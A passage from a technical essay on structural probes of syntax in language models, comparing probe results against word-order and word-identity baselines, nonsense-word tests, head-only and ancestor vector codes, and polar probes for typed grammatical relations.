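A structural probe couldn't apply this reasoning, though, even to vectors that contained exact depths and positions. Finding the nearest shallower word requires the depths of all the words in between, but the probe computes each distance from only two vectors. If self-contained features explain the probe's success, they must do so through a fixed formula that uses only the features of the two words being compared. This is a stricter condition than requiring the features of all the words together to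 determine the tree.

### Word order as a squared distance

Position is the easiest of these features to express as a squared distance, because a sentence read as a chain, with each word attached to the one before it, is a tree. The construction that gives each edge its own axis therefore applies. It places four words at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the squared distance between any two points equals the difference between the words' positions. Each coordinate records whether a word stands at or after a certain position, which depends on that word alone.

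A cruder code, in which one coordinate holds the position number, gives squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 where the chain has 1, 2 and 3. These have the same order, so the spanning tree and the distance correlation are also the same, although the probe's training loss would penalise the difference.

A probe can also mix word order with syntax, because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. If some rows of $B$ respond to position and others to syntax, the predicted squared distance is the sum of their contributions. Such a mixture can lower the training loss, since dependents usually stand near their heads. Part of a probe's output may therefore reflect only word order, and one cannot tell from a good overall score how large that part is.

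### The baselines of 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested four baselines that contain information useful for parsing but should not be able to parse. One is the chain just described, which needs no training. The other three start from ELMo's lowest layer, which builds a vector for each word from its letters and ignores the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Manning trained one probe directly on these vectors. They trained a second after replacing each word's vector with a weighted average over the whole sentence, in which the weight of another word halves with every place of distance. They trained a third after passing the vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, the same size as ELMo's first trained layer.

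| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted averages | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |

The chain recovers about half the edges because about half the edges join neighbouring words. It is poor at depth because it makes the first word the root. Word identity finds the root in more than half the sentences, as expected when the root is usually a verb, but recovers only about a quarter of the edges. Averaging adds 25 points of UUAS but does not improve the depth scores, probably because neighbouring words have similar averages, so averaging adds information about word order but not about depth.

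The untrained network is the strongest of the four, and its distance correlation of 0.73 is closer to BERT's 0.86 than to the chain's 0.58. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple deviations from a chain. However, the untrained network isn't a clean test of self-contained features, because a recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector even with random weights, and the probe can learn to use that mixture.

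None of the baselines combines a word's true depth with its position, and no published study seems to have tried this. One experiment could train an ordinary structural probe on vectors that contain each word's annotated depth, its position and a context-free word embedding. This would show how much of the probe's geometry single-token features can reproduce. Another could give a small parser the depths of all the words and let it choose between the left and right candidates for each word's parent, which would show how much of the tree these features determine. Both experiments would favor the reduction, because annotated depths are more accurate than any that a probe has read from a network.

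### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, also tested the role of word identity, by replacing real words with made-up ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They added regular endings by rule to pseudowords that look like plausible English, which gave 1,361 word types. They then replaced words in the test sentences of a web-English treebank wherever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed part of speech, and left the parse trees unchanged. They argued that a probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on the altered sentences.

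They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation, and a probe of the same form with a parser's training loss by UUAS. Two of their baselines came close to "word identity plus position". The first used the networks' own input embeddings, which contain no context, and the second used standard word embeddings joined to BERT's position vectors. Two more baselines ignored the words and used either the chain or a "majority tree" for each sentence length, built from the most frequent edges at that length in the training data.

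All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. The parser-style probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average across the three networks. For the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584.

These results show that the probes had been using word meaning, but not that the networks lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw that conclusion. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to use cues that happened to be in them. They say a fair test of the networks would need probes trained on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few pseudowords for that. The networks had also presumably never seen most of these pseudowords, so the pseudowords' vectors may have been unusual in ways that have little to do with meaning.

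Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided that last problem by using real words. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with another word that appears elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. Language-specific rules repaired details such as "a" and "an". The sentences are nonsense, but most are grammatical. Arps and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary sentences to predict directed trees, using two multilingual networks: mBERT, which computes each vector from the words on both sides, and mGPT, which processes text from left to right. The score is the percentage of words whose head the probe identifies correctly.

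| Language | mBERT, ordinary text | Drop on nonsense | mGPT, ordinary text | Drop on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Outside Arabic, the drops are between 3 and 7 points, much smaller than in the 2021 study. The two studies also differ in probe, score and networks, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the pseudowords. But Arps and colleagues also tried choosing replacements by part of speech alone, as the 2021 study did, and the probes did worse than with the more carefully chosen ones. At least some of the drop therefore comes from words that do not fit their grammatical slot. The larger drops for mGPT fit this explanation, since a left-to-right network has less context for working out the role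 of an unexpected word.

So the identity of the content words accounts for only a small part of the probes' accuracy. But both experiments leave the function words, the word order and the parts of speech unchanged, and a network that recorded only these surface features might pass both.

### Distance, depth and predictability

By 2025 critics had turned from word meaning to sentence structure. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, then checked whether each annotated edge in held-out web text appeared in the predicted spanning tree. They related the probes' success to the distance between the edge's two words in the sentence, the depth of its head in the tree, and how improbable each word was under the model given the words before it.

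Accuracy fell as edges grew longer and as heads lay deeper. For heads at depth 10, a trained probe did about as well as distances between the unprocessed activations. Surprisal mattered little, which fits the small drops in accuracy on nonsense made of real words, since a word can be very unexpected without changing its place in the tree. A classifier that predicted the probe's successes and failures from all these properties gave the same ranking.

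In natural text, long edges tend to differ from short ones in ways besides length, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 artificial sentences. To vary length alone, they put adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Separating the two by three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty of the sentence probably doesn't explain the drop, since it has only one noun and therefore only one possible subject. Either the probe is biased toward nearby words or the model's vectors represent the link more weakly when the words are farther apart.

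To vary depth, they used chains such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", in which each subject is equally close to its verb. Accuracy declined with depth here too, though it recovered somewhat for the last clause. In sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but also the closest together. Accuracy was highest for this pair, so length outweighed depth.

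The clearest sign of a bias towards neighbours comes from sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves". The probe tends to connect "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", although "cat" is not its subject, instead of connecting "cat" to "by". Position can't be the whole explanation, because the error was more common when both nouns had the same grammatical number and either could have been the verb's subject.

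Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing among them. The training data consist mostly of edges between adjacent words, which would bias the probe. The model may store syntax along a curved surface that no linear map can flatten without distortion. Or the model may fail to represent some sentences correctly. Only the first explanation supports the reduction to position.

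### Accuracy by grammatical relation

In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each grammatical relation in the Penn Treebank, using BERT-base and four other networks, the largest with six billion parameters. Averaged over relations, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of separation and then levels off. For many relations it falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the separation. Complement clauses are an exception, such as "I think he needs cookies", where the edge joins "think" and "needs". These edges range from very short to very long, and the probe recovers them about equally well at every length, which a probe that mainly measured word order could not do.

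They also wanted to explain why some relations score higher than others, and found that the variety of the words that serve as heads matters. Their measure of variety is an entropy, adjusted so that similar words count as partly the same:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's edges whose head is $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' embeddings, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. Two equally common, unrelated heads give an entropy of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.5, the inner sum rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the entropy falls to about 0.42 bits.

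For BERT-base, a regression over the 42 relations gives

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.045-0.082\,H-0.252\,\text{mean}(\ln\delta)+0.163\,\text{sd}(\ln\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the number of places between head and dependent. If every edge of a relation became twice as long, its predicted accuracy would fall by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of head entropy costs about 8. The positive last term means that, for the same average, relations with more varied lengths score higher. The three properties explain 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base, and between 61% and 75% in the other networks.

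Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the representation of syntax is less abstract than a grammar, because the probe's success depends on the particular words that fill a relation. They conjecture that attention is worse at linking dependents to heads when those heads point in many different directions. The regression can't establish this, because it relates averages for 42 relations, and a single matrix $B$ used for every relation might also do worst on the most varied ones even if the network represented them all equally well.

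Vigneaux and colleagues also found that probes on deeper layers are more likely to recover long edges than probes on earlier layers. They trained every layer's probe on the same sentences in the same way, so a bias towards short edges in the training data can't explain this difference. At least part of the effect of length must come from the vectors.

As a control, they ran the same analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its UUAS peaked at 9.3%, against 81.5% for BERT-base, and the effect of distance disappeared. They take this as evidence that the effect isn't an artefact of the score or the treebank. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the UUAS was already so low that it had little room to fall with distance. A random tree on 20 words recovers 10% of the edges on average. The shuffled network also scored far below the 26.8% that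 Hewitt and Manning got from word vectors without context, which suggests that shuffling did more than remove word order.

### The margin over the simple baselines

The usual reply is that structural probes still do far better than word order, and on the edge score this is convincing. BERT-large scores 33.6 points higher than the chain of adjacent words and 22.7 points higher than the untrained recurrent network. The five networks that Vigneaux and colleagues tested peak between 76% and 82%, far above the chain's 48.9%. Even on nonsense sentences, the parser-style probe that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained on BERT scored 20.4 points higher than word embeddings joined to position vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues, who report the bias towards nearby words, also find that probes perform far better than a linear-distance baseline.

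Probe distances can also change while a pair's positions and depths stay the same, as with the shorter distances that Chen and Chin found in finite clauses. In the baseline "What did she see him eat?", "him" and "eat" are the fifth and sixth words, as are "he" and "ate" in the finite "What did she think he ate?", and their depths match in the intended parses. The words differ, so word identity might explain the change. To check, Chen and Chin replaced the main verb's activation with one from a sentence of the other type and left the embedded clause's words alone. In 8 of the 13 models, the distance within the embedded clause and the distance from the question word to the embedded subject shifted in opposite directions. The effects are modest, about 5% to 20% of the baseline distance, but in those models at least, the distances depend on more than the two words and their places in the sentence.

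The reply is weaker for the distance correlation, the score most directly related to the geometry. On ordinary web text, the 2021 study found that BERT's structural probe scored only 0.078 higher than the majority tree, a baseline that contains no information about the words or their depths. Nobody has measured how much of that lead would remain against a baseline that included both.

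## Whether knowing each word's head is enough

Every word except "only" has the same head in both trees of "Give students only books". If each vector also identified its word's head, the vectors of a sentence would together determine its tree. But a structural probe computes each distance from just two vectors. The heads of two words determine the distance between them only when one word is the other's head or they share a head.

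### A code that stores only the head

Give each word $i$ of a sentence its own perpendicular unit vector $e_i$, and place the word at

$$x_i = 2e_i+e_{\text{head}(i)},$$

with the second term left out for the root. For two words with different heads, neither of which is the other's head, the difference between the points contains four separate vectors of lengths 2, 1, 2 and 1. The squared distance is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. If the words share a head, its vector cancels and 4 + 4 = 8 remains. If $j$ is the head of $i$, the difference is $2e_i-e_j-e_{\text{head}(j)}$, which gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The root has one vector fewer, so its edges come out at 5 and its other pairs at 9. For "the dog chased the cat", the squared distances are:

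| | the (first) | dog | chased | the (second) | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (first) | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| dog | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| chased | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| the (second) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| cat | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

In any tree, the code puts words joined by an edge at a distance of 6 or less and all other pairs at 8 or more. The minimum spanning tree therefore recovers every edge, and the UUAS is 100%. The code is inaccurate for words that are far apart in the tree. For example, the two instances of "the" are 4 edges apart, and "dog" and the second "the" are 3 apart, but the code puts both pairs at 10.

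Other weights don't remove this limit. With $x_i=a\,e_i+b\,e_{\text{head}(i)}$, and ignoring the root, the squared distance is $2a^2+2b^2-2ab$ between a word and its head, $2a^2$ between two words with the same head, and $2a^2+2b^2$ for all other pairs. A word is closer to its head than to its siblings only if its own vector has the larger weight ($b<a$). Since $2ab\le a^2+b^2$, the squared distance for the other pairs is at most twice that between a word and its head. In a real tree, two words can be ten times as far apart as a word and its head.

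### What the scores can and cannot separate

A high UUAS is therefore compatible with vectors that store nothing about the tree except each word's head. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, warn that UUAS alone is not enough to evaluate a structural probe for this reason, and they report the distance correlation beside it. The correlation does penalise the head-only code, but how much depends on the tree. Ranking all pairs of a sentence together gives:

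| Tree | UUAS of the head-only code | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog chased the cat" (5 words) | 100% | 0.95 |
| Balanced tree, two dependents per word, 15 words | 100% | 0.74 |
| Chain of 15 words with the root at one end | 100% | 0.34 |

English sentences lie between the last two. Chi and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and got an average distance correlation of 0.82, and Hewitt and Manning got up to 0.87 on English. Head-only vectors would probably not reach these values on long sentences, but nobody seems to have computed their score on a treebank. Such a baseline should also include word order, because adding the left-to-right chain to the head-only code would spread out all the pairs now tied at 10.

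Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommended UUAS over the distance correlation as a measure of syntax. One reason was that the difference in distance correlation between their parser and the structural probe largely disappeared when they took distances from the parser's predicted tree. They suggest that it may be easier to get distances from a good tree than a good tree from distances. This argument is sensible for someone who wants a parser, but if the question is what the geometry holds, it is a reason to prefer the distance correlation. Counting edges along a predicted tree uses the vectors of the whole sentence, while a structural probe computes each distance from only two vectors.

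Listing all of a word's ancestors, instead of only its head, restores the exact distances, as the earlier construction showed. There is also a code between the two. Let each word's vector be a new unit vector plus a fraction $\lambda$ of its head's vector:

$$x_i=e_i+\lambda\,x_{\text{head}(i)},\qquad x_{\text{root}}=\frac{e_{\text{root}}}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}} .$$

Every word then has the squared norm $1/(1-\lambda^2)$. The inner product of two words at tree distance $d$ is $\lambda^{d}/(1-\lambda^2)$, because each step up from either word to their lowest common ancestor multiplies it by $\lambda$. Therefore

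$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=\frac{2\,(1-\lambda^{d})}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

For $\lambda=\tfrac12$, words 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges apart have squared distances of 1.33, 2, 2.33 and 2.5, and no pair has a squared distance above 2.67. The head-only code is the same list cut off after two terms and doubled.

This fading list gets every distance in the right order, so its UUAS and distance correlation are both perfect, although the distances are badly wrong. The distance correlation can therefore show that vectors hold more than heads, but not that they hold complete ancestor lists. A plot of the probe's average prediction at each tree distance would distinguish the three codes, since it would be a straight line for complete lists, a curve that flattens for a fading list, and nearly flat beyond distance 2 for heads alone. A fading list would be natural for a transformer to build, since an attention layer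 could copy part of the head's vector into each dependent's, but this is a conjecture.

### How a fixed dictionary could name a word

All these codes use a vector $e_i$ for each word of the sentence. A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary for every sentence, so its entries can't represent "the third word of this particular sentence's tree" unless the network has a naming scheme, a code by which a vector identifies a head or an ancestor. In the ancestor code, the difference between word $i$ and its head is exactly $e_i$, so the direction of an edge identifies the dependent. We can therefore learn about the naming scheme by looking at which edges point the same way. There are at least four candidates for the scheme.

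Naming by position gives each place in the sentence its own direction, meaning, for example, "the word in place 7 lies at or above this one in the tree". Sentences of up to 50 words need about 50 directions. No two words in a sentence share a place, so the distances are exact. But the network must count from the start of the sentence, not the start of the text. If it counted from the start of the text, the dictionary would grow with the length of the document, and a probe trained on isolated sentences should do worse on the same sentences placed after other text. A relative name such as "my head is the next word" avoids the counting but doesn't identify the head. In "the dog chased the cat", both instances of "the" would have that feature, so they would look like dependents of the same noun.

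Naming by word uses one direction for each vocabulary entry. The direction for "dog", for example, means that the word "dog" lies at or above the current word. This takes tens of thousands of directions, about the size of the dictionaries that researchers train. It fails when a word occurs twice. The two instances of "the" in the example share the "the" feature and differ only in "dog" and "cat", so the distance between them is 2 instead of 4. The error is worse if the repeated word has dependents. In "the old dog chased the young dog", both dogs are at the same point, so the geometry doesn't show which one is old.

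A third possibility is the grammatical role. The dictionary then has one direction per relation, about 40 in the usual annotation schemes, and a word's vector counts the subjects, objects, determiners and so on at or above it in the tree. The two instances of "the" are again at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4, because both are determiners, one below a subject and the other below an object. Two adjectives on one noun, as in "big red dog", have identical vectors, so their distance is 0 instead of 2. The spanning tree would join "big" to "red" first and then connect only one of them to "dog", losing an edge. When the same relation occurs $m$ times in a row, the steps all point in the same direction, so the squared distance between the ends is $m^2$ instead of $m$. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", the same relation joins "believes" to "expects" and "expects"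 to "moves", so "believes" and "moves" would be at a squared distance of 4 instead of 2.

If the features recorded only whether a relation occurs above a word, and not how often, all the words below the chain's first link would instead coincide. Longer names would fix some of this. For example, the names "determiner of the subject" and "determiner of the object" put the two instances of "the" 4 apart. But 40 relations give 1,600 possible two-step names and 64,000 three-step names, and two adjectives on one noun would still share a name. Role-filler decompositions of sparse autoencoders use roles in a related way.

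The network could also make up a tag for each word as it reads the sentence, as in the random branch embedding. A structural probe would still work, with random errors, but a fixed dictionary could not include tags that were new each time. If the network instead drew tags at random from a fixed pool of 1,000, a 20-word sentence, which has 190 pairs of words, would have on average 0.19 pairs that share a tag. A dictionary could then contain the pool, but its entries would look meaningless to a person, because each would be active on some word and everything below it in the tree, in sentences that have nothing in common.

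| Naming scheme | Directions needed | "the" and "the" in the example (true distance 4) | Two adjectives on one noun (true distance 2) | Ends of a chain of three equal relations (true distance 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | about 50 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Word | tens of thousands | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grammatical role | about 40 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Tag made for the sentence | no fixed set | about 4 | about 2 | about 3 |

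Real networks could mix these schemes. Suppose that every edge has length 1, that two edges of the same type in one sentence have a cosine of $\rho$, and that edges of different types are perpendicular. The squared distance is then $2(1-\rho)$ between the two adjectives and $m+m(m-1)\rho$ between the ends of the chain. With $\rho=0.25$, the adjectives are at 1.5 instead of 2, and the ends of a chain of three are at 4.5 instead of 3. An exact fit needs $\rho=0$ within each sentence, but edges in different sentences may point the same way without affecting any distance.

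### Labels that name no other word

Research on parsing offers a way to store a tree without naming heads at all. In parsing as sequence labelling, a system assigns one label to each word, and a simple procedure turns the labels into a tree. Gómez-Rodríguez, Roca and Vilares (2023), in *4 and 7-bit Labeling for Projective and Non-Projective Dependency Trees*, use four yes-or-no facts per word:

- whether the word stands to the right of its head (the root counts as if it did);
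- whether it is the outermost dependent of its head on that side;
- whether it has dependents to its left;
- whether it has dependents to its right.

Four bits give 16 possible labels. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that no two projective trees (trees whose edges do not cross) have the same sequence of labels. Older bracket encodings, whose label sets grow with the data, needed about 111 labels on average over ten treebanks. The 4-bit labels cover 98.6% of the edges in those treebanks on average, and nearly all of them in English. A 7-bit version allows crossing edges and covers 99.9%. Hexatagging, from the same year, needs only 8 possible labels per word for projective trees, but *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025) notes that it also cannot represent crossing edges.

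Decoding goes through the sentence twice and keeps a stack, a list whose latest entry is always used first. Each "the" in the example has the label "left of its head, outermost, no dependents". Reading from right to left, the procedure puts "cat" on the stack because its label says that it has a left dependent. It then attaches the second "the" to "cat", because the label of "the" places its head to the right, and removes "cat" from the stack, because "the" is the outermost left dependent of "cat". Next it puts "chased" on the stack, attaches "dog" to "chased", and attaches the first "the" to "dog". A pass from left to right finds the edge from "chased" to "cat" in the same way.

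All four facts concern a word and its own head or dependents, and none of them identifies the head. Yet a network that stored them for every word, together with word order, would have stored the whole tree. Using a pretrained network and a small classifier trained to predict the labels, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues got both the head and the type of relation right for 94.7% of the Penn Treebank's words, compared with 95.3% for a strong conventional parser. The system learned to parse from annotated trees, so the result shows that one can predict the tree word by word from contextual vectors, but not that a language model stores these labels by itself.

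A structural probe couldn't use such labels, though, because the distance between two words also depends on the labels of the words around them. For example, suppose four words can form two trees, both rooted at word 1. One tree has edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the other has edges 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4. Words 2 and 4 have the same heads in both trees, but they are two edges apart in the first and three edges apart in the second.

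| | Edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | Edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | right, outermost, has right dependents | right, outermost, has right dependents |
| Word 2 | right, outermost, has right dependents | right, not outermost, no dependents |
| Word 3 | right, outermost, has right dependents | right, outermost, has right dependents |
| Word 4 | right, outermost, no dependents | right, outermost, no dependents |
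| Distance from word 1 to word 4 | 3 | 2 |

Words 1 and 4 have the same labels and positions in both trees, so any function of those features gives the same distance for both trees and is wrong for at least one. Adding word 4's depth would be enough to tell these two trees apart, but depth isn't enough in general. For example, a five-word sentence could have word 1 as its root and word 3 depending on word 1. In one tree, words 2, 4 and 5 all depend on word 3. In the other, word 2 depends on word 3, word 4 on word 1, and word 5 on word 4. Words 2 and 5 have the same positions, depths and labels in both trees, but they are 2 apart in one and 4 apart in the other.

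This shows only that a projective tree can be stored in four bits per token, without any information about pairs. If a network stored its trees only in this form, a structural probe should do badly on distances between words that are far apart. But the distances that probes predict correlate well with the tree distances, which suggests that the vectors hold more than these labels, or hold the same information in a form the probe can use more easily.

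### Clusters of grammatical relations

If names are roles, edges of the same type should point in the same direction. Chi and colleagues looked for this without giving the probe any relation labels. They trained structural probes on tree distances in multilingual BERT, mapping words to points in a 32-dimensional space, and took the difference between the points for each head and its dependent. They then plotted 100,000 of these difference vectors, from all 11 languages, in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The vectors formed clusters that largely matched the relations of Universal Dependencies, and French and English edges of the same type fell into the same clusters.

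The clusters also differed from the grammatical labels. Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives, which suggests that the identity or class of the word matters as well as its role. Other splits seem to depend on position. Definite articles at the start of a sentence formed their own cluster, adjectives before their noun were separate from adjectives after it, and phrases such as "in the garden" clustered with subjects near the beginning of the sentence and with objects otherwise. On this evidence, the names would combine role, word and position.

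The evidence has weaknesses that Chi and colleagues partly acknowledge. They did not measure how well the clusters agree with the labels, and t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. When they used principal component analysis instead, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, they saw no significant trends. More basically, difference vectors could cluster by relation even if the names were arbitrary tags. A determiner's edge always joins a determiner to a noun, so if the probe lets through any part-of-speech information, the two words' own parts of speech are enough to give all such differences something in common.

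Chi and colleagues' transfer experiments suggest that the ancestor features are not names of particular words. A probe trained on ten languages and tested on the eleventh recovered 70.4% of the edges on average, against 76.8% for a probe trained on the language itself and about 55% for the better of two simple baselines. The distance correlation was 0.79 for the transferred probe and 0.82 for the one trained on the language itself. If the features named particular words, a probe fitted to other languages would not be expected to preserve the names of words it had never seen. This evidence is not conclusive, because multilingual BERT shares some word pieces between languages and other researchers have found that it places translations of a word near each other. Chi and colleagues couldn't always separate these causes, though they saw some transfer even between languages with little shared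 vocabulary. The experiments also don't rule out features that name ancestors by position or tag, since both would transfer.

### The polar probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe to find typed directions. The polar probe is a linear map $B$, like the structural probe, but its loss has a second term. For pairs of edges, that term pushes the cosine towards 1 if they have the same type and towards 0 if they don't:

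$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{angle}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{angle}}=\text{average of }\big(\cos(Bs,Bs')-[\,\text{same type}\,]\big)^2 .$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are each the difference between the activations of two linked words, the bracket is 1 for edges of the same type and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 10. Since the sign of a direction distinguishes head from dependent, the probe also recovers which way each edge runs.

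The polar probe worked well on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two edges of the same type have a higher cosine similarity than two edges of different types. The probe scored 95%, compared with 50%, or chance, on a randomly initialised network. It found the correct head, direction and relation for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral, and it recovered as many undirected edges as the structural probe. It worked best with 128 dimensions.

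These results show that a linear map can extract typed directions, but not that the structural probe uses them. On the same measure, the structural probe scored 74%, below the raw activations' 80%. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the raw activations' score to words of the same part of speech lying close together. If the structural probe's points were sums of role names, its score should have been close to 100%. A probe trained only on distances evidently discards some information about types or mixes it with other things.

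The two parts of the polar probe's loss also conflict. If all edges of one type have the same direction, the points follow the role naming scheme and have its errors, so two adjectives on one noun are at distance 0. The distance term's target is 2, so training can only reach a compromise, which should show up in the distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues evaluated undirected edges, types and directions, but reported no distance correlation. Edge scores would reveal little of this conflict, because most words in a sentence have no sibling with the same relation.

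The controlled sentences of Diego-Simón and colleagues come closest to a test. They compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions in which a relative clause follows "book", such as "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional projection, the words of the main clause landed in almost the same places in every version, and the probe identified the types of relation inside the relative clause as well as it did outside. We would expect this if the model reused one name for all subjects. Role naming would then predict a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5 between "boy" and "fascinates", because two subject edges and one relative-clause edge separate them. The true distance is 3. Diego-Simón and colleagues did not report the distance they measured for this pair.

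The chains of embedded clauses in Diego-Simón and colleagues' later benchmark could also be used as a test. With three levels of embedding, role naming puts the outermost verbs at a distance of 9 instead of 3, but they scored these sentences only on whether the subject-verb edges appear in the spanning tree. No one seems to have compared the probe distance between two adjectives on one noun with that between two dependents of different types, either. A more direct test is to compute the cosine of same-type edges separately within and between sentences. All three tests need only existing probes and sentences. The published scores pool edges from the whole test set, so nearly all of their comparisons are between different sentences, where shared directions don't affect the tree distances.

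### Edge lengths by relation

Coenen and colleagues found that squared edge lengths in BERT-large range from about 1.2 for some relations to 2.5 for others. This fits role naming most easily, because if every relation has its own direction in the dictionary, it can also have its own strength. Naming by position gives no reason for an auxiliary's edge to be twice as long as a verb particle's. Naming by word allows the difference if some words have stronger names than others, since some relations use only a handful of words. With tags, the network would have to scale each tag according to the relation. But the lengths are averages over many sentences, and ordinary features that differ between the two linked words could produce the same averages. An auxiliary and its verb may be less alike than a verb and its particle in ways that have nothing to do with the tree.

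All the averages are also above the ideal value of 1, whereas evenly balanced errors would probably put some below it. The fading list predicts edges that are too long, because the probe can only rescale all its distances together, and a scale that suits distant words stretches the distances between neighbours. Noise would also lengthen edges, since any unrelated difference between two vectors adds to their squared distance. The average prediction for words five or ten edges apart would distinguish stretching from noise, but neither paper on BERT's edges nor the later work on typed directions gives it. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* reports another deviation, that prepositions lie unexpectedly close to the words they relate to.

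### Clause types

Chen and Chin found that clause type affects the probe's distance between an embedded subject and its verb, which bears on whether one name per relation is enough. Compared with their baseline questions, the distance was shorter in finite clauses and longer in infinitival ones, as in "What did she expect him to eat?". In their intended parse, the two words are always one edge apart.

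Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, a part of Chomsky's Minimalist Program in which a sentence is built in units called phases. They propose that a phase boundary separates the subject from the verb in both the infinitival and the finite clause, but that the finite clause is also a phase containing both words, which brings them closer together. They present this as one possible explanation and treat the change of sign as the firm result. To check that the choice of main verb did not cause the difference, they used "expect" for both clause types ("What did she expect he ate?"). The infinitival distance was still larger, by 0.19 to 0.39, in all 13 models.

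An ancestor code with fixed names can't produce such shifts. The main verb lies above both the embedded subject and the embedded verb, so its feature cancels when the probe subtracts one vector from the other. Only the embedded subject's name remains, and its length would have to depend on the type of clause. Position and word identity can't explain the whole difference either, since the distance also shifted when Chen and Chin replaced only the main verb's activation. Replacing it with the activation of another verb of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent direction. Role naming could explain the shifts by splitting "subject" into "subject of a finite clause" and "subject of an infinitive", which would make the dictionary slightly larger. A tag whose strength varies with the clause could also explain them.

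Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which needs only the identity of the head. Universal Dependencies usually treats "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", with "eat" as a second dependent of the same verb. The two words are then two edges apart, while "he" and "ate" are one edge apart. Chen and Chin note that such an analysis would lengthen the distance, and they rely on an automatic parser to confirm that the distance stays constant across their sentences. But they trained their probes on the Universal Dependencies treebank, not on that parser's output. If the treebank's annotators followed the usual convention, the probes were trained to predict a shorter distance in the finite clause. Replacing the main verb's activation could then work by changing which word the model treats as the head of "him".

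This explanation fails for the other pair that Chen and Chin measured, the question word and the embedded subject. Under the same convention, "what" and "him" are three edges apart in the infinitival question and "what" and "he" are two apart in the finite one, so the infinitival distance should be larger. In all 13 models, the finite distance was larger. The probes therefore pick up something in these sentences beyond the heads that the annotators marked, but it is still unclear whether it concerns the clause, the verb or the length of the question's path.

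## What the low rank of the probe shows

The naming schemes need anywhere from about 40 directions, for grammatical roles, to tens of thousands, for words. The number of dimensions a probe needs therefore looks like a way to choose between the schemes.

### The rank experiment of 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained probes on ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, changing only the probe rank $k$. The layers have 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two. Parsing accuracy stopped improving once $k$ reached 64 or 128, at about the same rank in all three models. Hewitt and Manning found this similarity curious but did not explain it.

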